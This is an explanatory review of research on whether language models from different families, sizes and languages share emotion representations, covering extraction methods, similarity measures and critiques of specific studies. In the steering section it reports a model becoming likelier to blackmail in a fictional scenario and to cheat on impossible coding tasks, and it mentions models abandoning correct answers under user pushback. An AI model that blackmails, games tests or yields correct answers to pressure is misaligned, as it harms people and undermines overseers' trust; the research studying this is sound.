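# Whether language models share the same representations of emotion across model families, sizes and languages

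## How emotion representations are found and compared between models

Emotion representations are patterns in a language model's internal numbers that correspond to emotion concepts such as joy, fear or guilt. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, much of it about people, and a network that represents whether a character is desperate or calm can better predict what the character does next. Researchers can locate these patterns and measure how they relate to one another. In several models, similar emotions lie close together and pleasant ones lie opposite unpleasant ones, roughly as psychologists would arrange them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) stress that finding these patterns does not imply that a model feels anything.

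It is less clear whether every model arranges emotions in the same way. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives two reasons to investigate. The first is scientific: an arrangement that recurs across developers and sizes would seem to come from learning to predict language in general, while one found in only a single model would suggest that its training recipe is responsible. The second is practical, since a safety tool that relies on one model's emotion vectors can be justified in another model only if the vectors transfer.

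### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in its embedding table, which holds one vector (a row of numbers) per token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 46 of them in Google's Gemma 2 27B. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes this running vector, called the residual stream, as a state that every layer reads from and adds to. Activations are the numbers in the residual stream at a given layer for a given token, and Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 of them per token and layer. The embedding-table entry for "cold" is the same in every sentence, but a few layers up, the activations on "cold" differ between "the drink was cold" and "the reply was cold" because the layers have mixed in information from the earlier words.

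Developers often release a model both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to act as an assistant. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and often share training data or derive from the same earlier model.

### From stories to emotion vectors

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents one emotion concept. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means, and the current version of the method comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026) repeated the method on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and described the steps in detail in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

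Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics, without naming the emotion. Hollowell ran all of them through Gemma and recorded the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging over a story's tokens and then over an emotion's stories gives one mean per emotion. The vector is what remains after a subtraction:

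emotion vector for joy = mean activation on joy stories − mean activation over all 171 emotions

Subtracting the average removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. The average depends on which emotions are in the list, so a joy vector made with a list of 21 emotions differs from one made with 171. Finally, Hollowell ran the model on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions along which its activations varied most, and removed enough of these directions from the emotion vectors to account for half of that variation.

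Jeong reads only the final token of short third-person passages, uses 21 emotion categories, and takes the vectors from whichever layer separates the emotions best, whereas Hollowell fixed the layer in advance at two thirds of the model's depth. In a variant where the model itself writes the emotional text, Jeong varied eight such settings, including the number of prompts and the position of the token, and the resulting arrangements of emotions within the same model were almost unrelated (correlations of about .02 to .03). So when two papers disagree about two models, a difference in method is the first explanation to consider.

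A probe is another way in. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as an emotion label, from activations. Training makes a probe more sensitive than a difference of means, and also readier to latch on to accidents of the dataset. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to tell 15 emotions apart in dialogues, including dialogues where the speaker hides the emotion, and it scored between 39 and 83 percent depending on the type of dialogue, against 6.7 percent for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion in them, and the team suspected that it had overfitted. (Many papers also use "probe" for a plain emotion vector.)

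### Valence, arousal and principal components

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) placed affect concepts on a circle, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180. According to *Chapter 5* of an online psychology textbook, Russell had asked people to sort 28 emotion words by similarity and found that valence and arousal were the two dimensions behind their sorting.

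A model's emotion geometry is the way its emotion vectors are arranged, including which lie close together, which are opposed, and which main axes they spread along. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Principal component analysis finds the main axes along which emotion vectors vary. The 171 emotion vectors can be treated as points in a space of 4,608 dimensions. The first component (PC1) is the direction along which the points spread most, and the second (PC2) is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it. In Hollowell's replication, PC1 accounts for 26.7 percent of the variation and runs from terrified and hysterical to optimistic and cheerful. PC2 accounts for 13.4 percent and runs from nostalgic and serene to playful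 and outraged. The analysis doesn't use human ratings, so researchers add the labels "valence" and "arousal" afterwards. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so researchers have to decide which end counts as positive.

### Why raw coordinates do not line up

The cosine between two models' joy vectors often cannot be computed, because the vectors have different numbers of coordinates. Vectors from the three sizes of Gemma 2, for example, have 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 coordinates. Even when the numbers match, the cosine means very little, because coordinate 300 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 300 in the other.

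*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that rotating all the coordinates of a model's residual stream, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves its outputs unchanged for every input. Two models can therefore behave identically while their joy vectors are at right angles. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found something close to this among nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a very small model. A tool trained to reconstruct one copy's activations did worse on another copy than always guessing the average would, and a single fitted rotation recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is a single-author preprint on tiny models, and its claim that the rotations are uniformly random deserves caution. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do acquire a special role, and tentatively attributes this to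 Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Even so, a special coordinate in one model has no inherent counterpart in another.

All the ways round the problem rest on quantities that a rotation leaves alone.

### Correlating similarity tables

Rotation doesn't change the angles between vectors, so the simplest solution is to compare angles. This means computing the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors within each model, putting each model's results in a similarity table, and correlating the two tables. Neuroscientists use the same technique, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains.

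Take four emotions and two models with invented numbers. Ranking the six pairs from most to least similar gives:

| Pair | Cosine in A | Cosine in B | Rank in A | Rank in B | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy–calm | .5 | .6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| anger–sadness | .3 | .2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| calm–sadness | −.2 | −.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| joy–sadness | −.5 | −.7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| joy–anger | −.6 | −.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
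| calm–anger | −.7 | −.6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation compares only ranks. For n pairs whose squared rank differences add up to D, it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)). Here n and D are both 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or .83.

This correlation partly reflects agreement between the models, but a high correlation can come mostly from the division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Both models rank the two same-valence pairs (joy–calm and anger–sadness) as more similar than the four mixed pairs. Two models that shared only that split, and ordered the pairs at random within each group, would have an average correlation of .69. The correlation also doesn't show where the models differ. Here, they disagree about whether calm and anger or joy and sadness are the most opposed.

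The score also depends on the choice of statistic. On the same six pairs, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the cosine between the two tables are both .97. Jeong reports Spearman correlations, while Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, reports cosines, so a .83 from one and a .99 from the other do not show that the second set of models is more alike. A table of 21 emotions has 210 pairs, but each emotion appears in 20 of them, so the entries are not independent and standard significance tests overstate the evidence. It is safer to shuffle the emotion labels many times and recompute the score each time.

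### Fitting a linear map

Researchers can also use Procrustes alignment, which finds the single rotation (possibly with a mirror flip) and rescaling that bring one model's emotion vectors as close as possible to the other's.

The map has to be this rigid for a close fit to be evidence that two models' representations are similar. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a similarity score which ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot tell representations apart once they have at least as many coordinates as there are examples. Emotion vectors are well past that point, with thousands of coordinates and only 171 examples. A map that could also stretch and shear could therefore carry almost any set of 171 vectors exactly onto any other.

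The other safeguard is to test the map on emotions that were not used to fit it. Hollowell splits the 171 emotions into five groups, fits the map on four, and predicts the vectors of the fifth. A prediction is correct if the nearest of the target model's 171 emotion vectors is the one for that emotion. If the map correctly predicts the vector for guilt without having been fitted on guilt, then guilt must relate to the other emotions in much the same way in both models.

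Such a success is harder to interpret as evidence about the models' internal processing. In one version of the test, Hollowell built the two sets of vectors from stories on different topics. A simple count of the words in the stories, with no fitted map, picked the right emotion about 88 percent of the time, matching the maps' accuracy. The models may therefore agree because the wording of the texts they both read already separates the emotions. The map also covers only the part of each model's activation space that the emotion vectors span.

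### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, is a close relative of the similarity table. Run the same texts through both models and collect the activations in two matrices X and Y, one row per text, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula amounts to tabulating how similar every pair of texts is within each model and taking the cosine between the two tables. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) sets out, the score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when either representation rotates or changes its overall scale. The two models may also have different widths.

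CKA uses dot products, while the similarity table of emotion vectors uses cosines, so CKA gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues consider this an advantage, because separately trained networks tend to share their large principal components. It can mislead when comparing emotion representations, though, because a text's topic, length and style also affect the activations, probably more than its emotion does. Two models could have a high CKA on emotional texts because of those factors alone.

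### Correlating PC1 with human ratings

Researchers can compare each model with people instead of with other models. The common benchmark is a set of ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. Researchers test whether emotions' positions on PC1 correlate with their rated pleasantness, and their positions on PC2 with their rated arousal.

Only 45 of the 171 emotions have ratings in that set, so the confidence intervals are wide. Hollowell's valence correlation for base Gemma 2 27B was .72, with a 95 percent interval from .54 to .85. The arousal result was fragile, because arousal no longer fell on PC2 when Hollowell refitted the components on the 45 rated emotions alone. PC2 and PC3 explain similar shares of the variation there (13.4 and 11.6 percent), and a modest change in the data can mix two components that close. The match with human ratings also varies by layer. *Latent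 Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two-dimensional emotion maps against human valence and arousal scores at every layer, and found a significant match in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B but only 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

Two models can each agree with human ratings without agreeing closely with each other. If the PC1 positions in both models correlate .72 with the same ratings, the correlation between the models could in principle be as low as .04, because each may differ from the ratings in its own way. PC1 and PC2 together also leave out about 60 percent of the variation in Hollowell's vectors, including most of what would distinguish, for example, guilt from shame.

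### Anisotropy

Cosines can also be unreliable because some models' activations all point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, a property called anisotropy. Jeong measures it as the average cosine between a model's activations on twenty neutral sentences, such as a remark about the day of the week. Across twelve small models, it ranged from .49 to .997.

If two activation vectors of equal length have a cosine of .5, the difference between them is as long as the vectors themselves. At .997, it is about 8 percent of their length. Emotion vectors are such differences, so in a highly anisotropic model they are small compared with the activations, and rounding errors and other noise make up a larger share of them. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, the model with the .997 cosine, had a similarity table that correlated at only about .2 with that of every other model, including its own instruction-tuned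 version. The table may hold too little signal to support any conclusion, so these low correlations do not establish that the model arranges emotions differently.

Rescaling the table afterwards does not help. Subtracting a constant from all the cosines and dividing by another preserves their ranks, so the Spearman correlation stays the same. The Pearson correlation does not change either. A fix would have to change the vectors before the cosines are computed, for example by removing the dominant shared directions. Jeong did not try this, and recommends reporting anisotropy with every comparison and distrusting values above about .95.

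### Three things "the same representation" can mean

Papers on this subject use "the same", "shared" and "universal" for claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that both models carry information about emotion. A probe can support this claim by identifying a text's emotion from either model's activations, with accuracy well above chance and on texts unlike those it was trained on. This doesn't show how the emotions are arranged relative to one another. One model might represent anger as close to fear and another as close to disgust, and a probe could do equally well in both. Since even word counts are enough to identify many emotions, it would be surprising if a capable language model failed this test.

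A stronger claim is that models have a similar emotion geometry, meaning that they arrange emotions similarly relative to one another. Similarity tables and linear maps evaluated on held-out data test this directly. CKA tests it more loosely, and correlations with human ratings test it only indirectly, by comparing each model with people. Most research that compares emotions across models makes some version of this claim, ranging from a shared split between pleasant and unpleasant emotions to a match in the finer relations among 171 emotions.

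The last claim is that both models use their emotion vectors in the same way. Measures of geometry can't settle this, because each model's later layers process the residual stream through their own weights. The direct test is steering, which means adding an emotion vector to the residual stream while the model runs and observing how the output changes. When Sofroniew and colleagues did this in a single model, its stated preferences between activities shifted. To show this for two models, researchers would need to steer both under matched conditions and compare the effects.

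Two models can arrange emotions similarly and still behave very differently. Jeong compared the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, whose similarity tables correlate at .81. Under repeated pushback from a user, Qwen abandoned a correct answer in 80 percent of scenarios and Llama in 20 percent. Jeong did not trace the yielding to emotion vectors, so the difference could come from another part of the network and does not show that the two models use their emotion representations differently.

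## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most later comparisons between models start from a result Anthropic published in April 2026. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's large commercial models, and found that their arrangement roughly matches how people arrange emotion words. Adding the vectors to the model's activations as it ran also changed its behaviour. Hollowell used the same method on Gemma, but some details of the original study matter for judging whether another model's results match.

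### Writing the stories

The 171 words include standard emotions such as angry and afraid, but also sleepy, stubborn, greedy and worn out. The list leans towards unpleasant states. The team later sorted the words into ten clusters, and 116 fell into clusters made up mostly of such states. Because the method subtracts the average over all 171 emotions, its zero point is fairly unpleasant rather than neutral. The vector for calm therefore means something like "calmer and more pleasant than the typical word on this list".

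Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories itself. Each prompt supplied an emotion and one of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a traveller whose delayed flight makes them miss an important event. Every emotion was paired with every topic, so the topic alone gives no clue to the emotion. The model was told to use a mix of first-person and third-person narration, to avoid the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one of the calm stories, a man learns that his promotion party is off because the office has flooded, decides that this suits him, and goes back to his reports.

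That makes 205,200 stories in total. The team read 300 of them, ten for each of thirty emotions, to check that the intended emotion came through. The stories don't seem to follow the ban on synonyms completely. In one of the published happy stories, a man's laugh is "surprised and delighted", and the man with the cancelled party has a relaxed posture. Both words are on the list of 171, and each is nearly a synonym of the word it was supposed to replace. The vectors may therefore differ partly because of ordinary emotion vocabulary in the stories.

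### From activations to vectors

The team then averaged Sonnet 4.5's activations on these stories, starting at the 50th token. Most of the published results come from one layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The team chose that depth because activations in later layers reflect what the situation means for the text that comes next, while those in early layers mostly reflect the emotional connotation of individual words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the two versions of the message differ only in the dose, either 1,000 milligrams or a life-threatening 8,000. In early layers the emotion vectors show no systematic difference at the digit that changes, but in later layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose.

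The team noticed that features of a text unrelated to emotion could still activate the difference-of-means vectors, which is why the recipe also removes the directions that dominate neutral dialogue. They had a model write these dialogues about programming, factual questions and practical tasks, with instructions to leave out all emotion, including pleasantries such as "Great question!". If u₁ to uₖ are the directions to remove, each emotion vector v becomes:

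v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − … − (v·uₖ)uₖ

The cleaned vector v′ is at right angles to every removed direction, so it no longer responds to whatever varies most in neutral conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues report that removing these directions reduced some of the noise from token to token, but that their qualitative findings also hold without this step.

A vector made this way might respond only to Claude's own style of fiction, so the team searched large collections of documents and chats for the passages that activated each vector most strongly. These passages generally fitted that vector's emotion. The team also looked at which words each vector makes the model more likely to output, which for "sad" include "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

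### How the emotions are arranged

The first principal component (PC1) accounts for 26 percent of the variance among the 171 vectors and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 accounts for 15 percent and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. At some layers, however, the arousal axis is a mixture of PC2 and PC3, so a later study that finds arousal on PC3 in another model has not necessarily found a difference from Claude.

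Across the 45 emotions that Russell and Mehrabian's ratings cover, PC1 correlates .81 with rated pleasantness (95 percent confidence interval about .68 to .89), and PC2 correlates .66 with rated arousal (about .45 to .80). Hollowell's valence correlation of .72 for Gemma is inside the interval for Claude's .81, so it gives little reason to think that Gemma's arrangement is less human-like than Claude's.

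The team also asked Claude to rate all 171 words for valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 7. On the same 45 words, its ratings correlated with the human ones at .92 for valence and .90 for arousal, higher than either of the two main components of its vectors did. This is not very surprising, since the components have to summarise everything that varies among the vectors, and Claude may have seen published ratings of this kind in training.

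PC1 and PC2 together leave 59 percent of the variance unexplained, and clustering gives some idea of what the rest contains. The team used k-means, which puts each word in exactly one group. They tried several numbers of groups and reported the result for ten, which Claude named.

| Cluster | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | joyful, excited, optimistic |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, serene, safe |
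| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, thankful, relieved |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, smug, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, depressed, sleepy |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | furious, contemptuous, stubborn |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | terrified, disgusted, amazed |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, guilty, nostalgic |

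Anger and fear form separate clusters, though they would be close together on a map of only pleasantness and arousal, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal. More surprisingly, proud is grouped with vengeful and spiteful instead of with joyful, and disgusted with terrified instead of with contemptuous. K-means assigns every word to one cluster, even a word near a boundary, so a single word's placement means little and should not be expected to recur in another model.

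To check whether the arrangement also holds at other layers, the team built a similarity table at each of fourteen evenly spaced layers in the central part of the model and took the cosine between every pair of tables. The arrangement was fairly stable, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones, so the geometry doesn't depend on having picked one particular layer. Some stability is expected, because each layer adds to a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier layers.

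Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this very surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model might show a similar structure when applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, and they treat the geometry as a sanity check on the vectors. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, has since shown that fixed word vectors identify many of the emotions in such stories.

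### The same arrangement twice in one model

The team had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. From these they extracted one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two vectors for the same emotion are nearly at right angles, but the similarity tables of the two sets are very alike, and both resemble the table from the stories. Matching tables from two models may therefore not mean that their vectors represent the same thing.

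Claude therefore contains at least two sets of emotion vectors that point in different directions but have roughly the same geometry. When the team steered a reply to a plain greeting with the current speaker's "afraid" vector, the model wrote as someone frightened and asking for help. When they used the other party's "afraid" vector, it offered reassurance. So even within one model, sets of vectors with matching similarity tables can have different effects.

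### Steering

The steering experiments are the main reason to think that the vectors influence the model's behaviour and are not just a by-product of reading emotional text. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, and added one of 35 emotion vectors to its activations on some of the activities. Pleasant emotions generally made the model more likely to choose an activity and hostile ones less likely. The better a vector's activation had predicted the model's preferences without steering, the more steering with it shifted the model's choices, and this relationship was close (r = .85). Steering with the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario and to cheat on programming tasks with impossible requirements, while "calm" made both less likely. Valence alone does not explain these effects, since steering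 towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The blackmail tests used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

### What the team concludes

Sofroniew and colleagues think that the model learned these emotion concepts from human-written text during its initial training, and that it reuses the same representations when later training has it play one character, the assistant. In support of this, they found that the vectors apply equally to the assistant, users and fictional characters, and that replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar vectors.

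Sofroniew and colleagues call the result "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They make no claim about whether Claude feels anything. They point out that human emotions involve a body and usually persist, whereas the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, which may be a character's if Claude is writing a story. They could not rule out a lasting emotional state that their methods missed. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), an outside assessment, similarly argues that the evidence so far concerns emotion concepts and not complete artificial emotions.

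The claim about initial training is plausible, but the geometric evidence for it is incomplete. To study how later training changed the strength of emotion activations, the team applied the finished model's vectors to the base model, assuming the vectors kept their meaning, and did not extract a separate set from the base model. The finished model's vectors also predict the base model's preferences, but the paper doesn't show that the 171 emotions are arranged the same way in both models.

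### What a single closed model leaves open

Results from one model cannot show whether its emotion geometry is general or specific to Anthropic's training. Outside researchers cannot easily add Claude to a comparison with other models, because its weights are closed and they cannot record its activations on new texts. Anthropic has also not disclosed how many layers the model has, so researchers can choose a layer "about two thirds of the way through" another model but cannot tell exactly which layer was used in Claude.

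Barenholtz notes that the original stories were also not released, although the team published the 171 words, the 100 topics, the prompts and five sample stories for each of twelve emotions. Later studies have had to rebuild the corpus from the description, and the results can differ a good deal from the original. Barenholtz used a corpus from an independent replication by Ogunlana, in which a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote one story per topic for twelve emotions, along with some neutral dialogues. Of the 1,300 texts, 493 were removed, almost all because they named an emotion. The remaining texts included 709 stories, compared with 14,400 for the same twelve emotions in the original.

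Anyone rebuilding the corpus also has to decide who writes it. Sonnet 4.5 read its own stories, so its vectors reflect both how it represents emotions and how it writes about them. If Claude also writes the stories for a study of Gemma, as it did for Hollowell, some of the agreement between the two models could come from how Claude writes. If each model writes its own stories, a difference in geometry could come from either the model or the texts. A cleaner design would have several models read the same corpora, each by a different writer, and compare how much the geometry changes with the reader and with the writer.

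## Twelve small models from six families

Jeong's study gave twelve small models a single set of texts. The models have public weights and between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They belong to six families: Google's Gemma-3 1B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 1.7B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The study includes a base model and an instruction-tuned one from each family.

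Jeong concludes that five of the six families have nearly the same emotion geometry. The study also found that changing how a single model's vectors are made can alter the geometry far more than switching to a different model does. This second finding is as important as the first because it affects how the agreement between families can be interpreted.

### The passages and the script

The 21 categories are twenty emotions, such as afraid, guilty, hopeful and exasperated, plus neutral. For every model, the same script averages the last-token activations over each category's passages and subtracts the average over all 21 categories. The main software library for reading activations supports only eight of the twelve models, so Jeong used a different library for the other four, after checking on one model that both libraries give nearly identical vectors (cosine .999998).

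The study used very few passages. Jeong mentions several per emotion in the main text but 21 in total in an appendix. An earlier study of small models, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), used three per emotion. With so few passages, topics can't average out as they did over Sofroniew and colleagues' 1,200 stories per emotion, so each emotion's vector also reflects the topics of its passages. If the guilty and sad passages were both set in a hospital, every model would probably put guilt and sadness closer together because of the shared setting.

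For each model, the script then picks the layer where the average cosine between the 21 emotion vectors is lowest, which Jeong intended to be the layer where the emotions are furthest apart. This criterion doesn't work well once the average has been subtracted. The vectors then sum to zero, so if they all have the same length, their average cosine is −1/20, the lowest possible value, however they are arranged. A layer where anger and hostility nearly coincide could therefore score as well as one where they are far apart. The chosen layers lie between 35 and 58 percent of the way through the models. A poor choice of layer would more likely lower the agreement between models than raise it, so this isn't a serious problem for the main result, but it does weaken Jeong's suggestion that each family has a characteristic depth at which it represents emotion.

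### Agreement among five families

Leaving Gemma aside, there are ten pairs of instruction-tuned models. Their similarity tables correlate at between .74 (Qwen and Llama 3.1) and .92 (Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1), with a mean of .83. Qwen and Llama 3.2, which responded so differently to pushback, are near the average at .81. The base models give similar figures. A base model and its own tuned version usually agree even more closely:

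| Family | Anisotropy, base / tuned | Spread of cosines, base / tuned | Agreement of base with tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | .997 / .982 | .333 / .165 | .190 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | .830 / .848 | .127 / .130 | .975 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | .854 / .808 | .123 / .118 | .922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .649 / .627 | .104 / .103 | .918 |
| Mistral 7B | .532 / .491 | .097 / .093 | .985 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .642 / .680 | .096 / .106 | .950 |

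The spread is the standard deviation of the 210 cosines in a model's similarity table. Without Gemma, the last column averages .95 (Jeong gives .927, which doesn't match the individual values). So in these five families, training a model to be an assistant barely changes how it arranges the 21 emotions by this measure.

Jeong writes that correlations as high as those between families would be unusual even between repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. The study includes no such runs, so it has no ceiling to compare .83 with.

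Valence could account for a good part of the agreement, as in the earlier example with four emotions. If neutral and reflective count as pleasant, the list has ten pleasant and eleven unpleasant categories. The tables of two models that shared only this split would correlate at about .75 on average, slightly above the lowest correlation among the ten model pairs. Valence alone would probably produce a lower correlation in practice, because real tables don't divide so cleanly. Correlating only the 55 pairs of unpleasant emotions would show how much finer structure the models share, but Jeong doesn't report this.

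The passages are a bigger concern because all twelve models read the same few texts. Anything that makes two passages alike, including their wording, could place the same two emotions close together in every model. The study doesn't test whether a model's table stays the same with a second set of passages. The vectors do seem to carry some information about emotion. When Jeong steered nine small models with emotion vectors in the earlier study, an outside classifier detected a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons. But the passages could still have influenced the distances between the vectors.

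### Gemma-3 1B

Gemma's base model correlates at only about .2 with every other model. Its tuned version correlates at .53 to .63 with the tuned models of the other five families, which is still lower than any pair among those five. Jeong leaves both versions out of the .74 to .92 range, arguing that Gemma's representation is less mature. That may be right, but the argument risks being circular if Gemma's disagreement with the other models is part of the reason for excluding it. With Gemma included, the result is that five of the six families agree closely.

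The base model's extreme anisotropy is the main reason to doubt that this .2 reflects a real difference in how it arranges emotions. Jeong first tried to correct for the anisotropy by rescaling every entry in a model's table:

new entry = (old entry − (1 − anisotropy)) / spread

The formula subtracts the anisotropy and divides by the spread. Both are constant within a model, so the formula does not change the correlations between tables. For example, if the anisotropy is .1 and the spread is .2, entries of .5, .3 and −.2 become 2, 1 and −1.5, which are in the same order.

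Removing the dominant directions before computing the cosines is still an option, and there is some indirect support for trying it on Gemma. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that Gemma-3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters look anomalous on a measure unrelated to emotion, and that removing the largest principal component eliminates the anomaly. The smaller 1B model may behave differently.

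The number format is another possible cause. Jeong ran every model in float16, a 16-bit format that can't hold numbers above 65,504. According to Unsloth, which makes software for training models, the activations of Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B exceed this limit, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, avoids the problem. Jeong's run of the base model produced no valid averages from about layer 12 of 26 onwards. The emotion vectors come from layer 9, before the breakdown, but Jeong acknowledges that only a rerun in another format would show how much of the .997 is a numerical artefact.

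The breakdown also undermines one of the claims about tuning. The script chose layer 9 in the base model and layer 15 in the tuned one, and Jeong counts this shift among the effects of tuning. But the script couldn't have chosen layer 15 in the base model, because it had no valid values for that layer.

### Maturity and size

Jeong describes an immature representation as one with high anisotropy and a low spread of cosines, reasoning that a low spread means the model hardly distinguishes between emotions. Gemma's base model, Jeong's example of immaturity, has the highest spread of the twelve models at .333, twice the next highest. Jeong treats the drop to .165 in the tuned version as part of the evidence that tuning gave the model a proper emotion geometry, but by Jeong's definition the drop would be evidence of the opposite.

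Reversing the definition wouldn't help much, because spread doesn't measure maturity. Cosines spread widely when the vectors vary mostly along a few directions, since many pairs then point almost the same way or almost opposite ways. Those directions could represent valence or something irrelevant, such as passage length.

The same confusion affects the trend with size. Across the twelve models, anisotropy falls as parameter count rises (Spearman correlation −.82), and so does the spread (−.89). Jeong takes this to mean that larger models distinguish more sharply between emotions, but by the paper's own definition, a falling spread would imply the reverse. The anisotropy trend has a clear meaning, but it rests on little data. Without the two Gemma models, the correlation weakens to −.69. The remaining ten models are five pairs of close relatives, and averaging each pair leaves five points.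 If there were no underlying trend, five points would still show a correlation this strong, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time.

In the earlier study, Jeong found no consistent effect of size on how well models separate emotions. SmolLM2 1.7B did better than Mistral 7B, and Llama 3.2 3B did better than Llama 3.1 8B. That study mostly compared vectors from stories that the models wrote themselves, and this difference in method matters a great deal.

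### Given passages and generated stories

For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong also made emotion vectors from the tuned model's own writing. The model writes stories about an emotion, and the script records activations as it writes. The table below shows how well different versions of the procedure agree within the same model:

| Comparison within one model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
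| Given passages and generated stories, both in 16-bit | .09 | .36 |
| Generated stories under two sets of settings, both in 16-bit | .02 | .03 |
| Generated stories in 16-bit and in 8-bit | .22 | .53 |
| Given passages in 16-bit and generated stories in 8-bit | .41 | .33 |

Under the passage method, the similarity between Mistral's emotion representations and those of another company's model, Llama, is .74 or higher. Mistral's representations are far less similar to the ones another method extracts from Mistral itself.

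The two procedures compared in the first row differ in more than reading versus writing, although Jeong presents everything else as held constant. With given passages, the script reads the last token at the layer that scored best and subtracts the average over all emotions. With generated stories, it reads a token halfway through the story at the middle layer and subtracts the average over neutral stories. Any of these differences could contribute to the low agreement.

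The choice of what to subtract can matter a lot. Suppose that happiness and sadness are exact opposites when measured from the average emotion, each at a distance of 1, so their cosine is −1. Suppose also that the average emotion is 2 away from neutral text, at right angles to the happy–sad line. When measured from neutral text, both vectors share a large component that just means "emotional", and their cosine is (4 − 1)/5, or .6.

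This probably explains why Jeong, in the earlier study, found no small model in which opposite emotions had a negative cosine (the cosine between happy and sad was .32 in SmolLM2). Jeong subtracted neutral text, whereas Anthropic's team subtracted the average over all emotions, so positive cosines between opposites are not surprising. Jeong described the result as a failure of Anthropic's method at small scale and suggested that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence.

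The second row of the table comes from changing eight settings together:

- the number of prompts
- the number of stories per prompt
- whether the model always picks the likeliest next token or samples at random
- the maximum length of a story
- which token the script reads
- which layer it reads
- whether the prompt uses the model's chat format
- what the script subtracts

Jeong did not vary the settings one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most. (The paper's text and one of its figures also disagree about whether one of these versions ran in 8-bit. The figure, which has both in 16-bit, must be right, because otherwise the second and third rows would be the same comparison.)

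Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The main settings use five prompt templates and ten stories per template, and the model always picks the most likely next token. The same prompt should therefore produce the same story each time, which leaves about five distinct stories per emotion. The alternative settings use one story from one prompt. Tables built on so little text could differ a lot even if the model's representation of emotion were stable.

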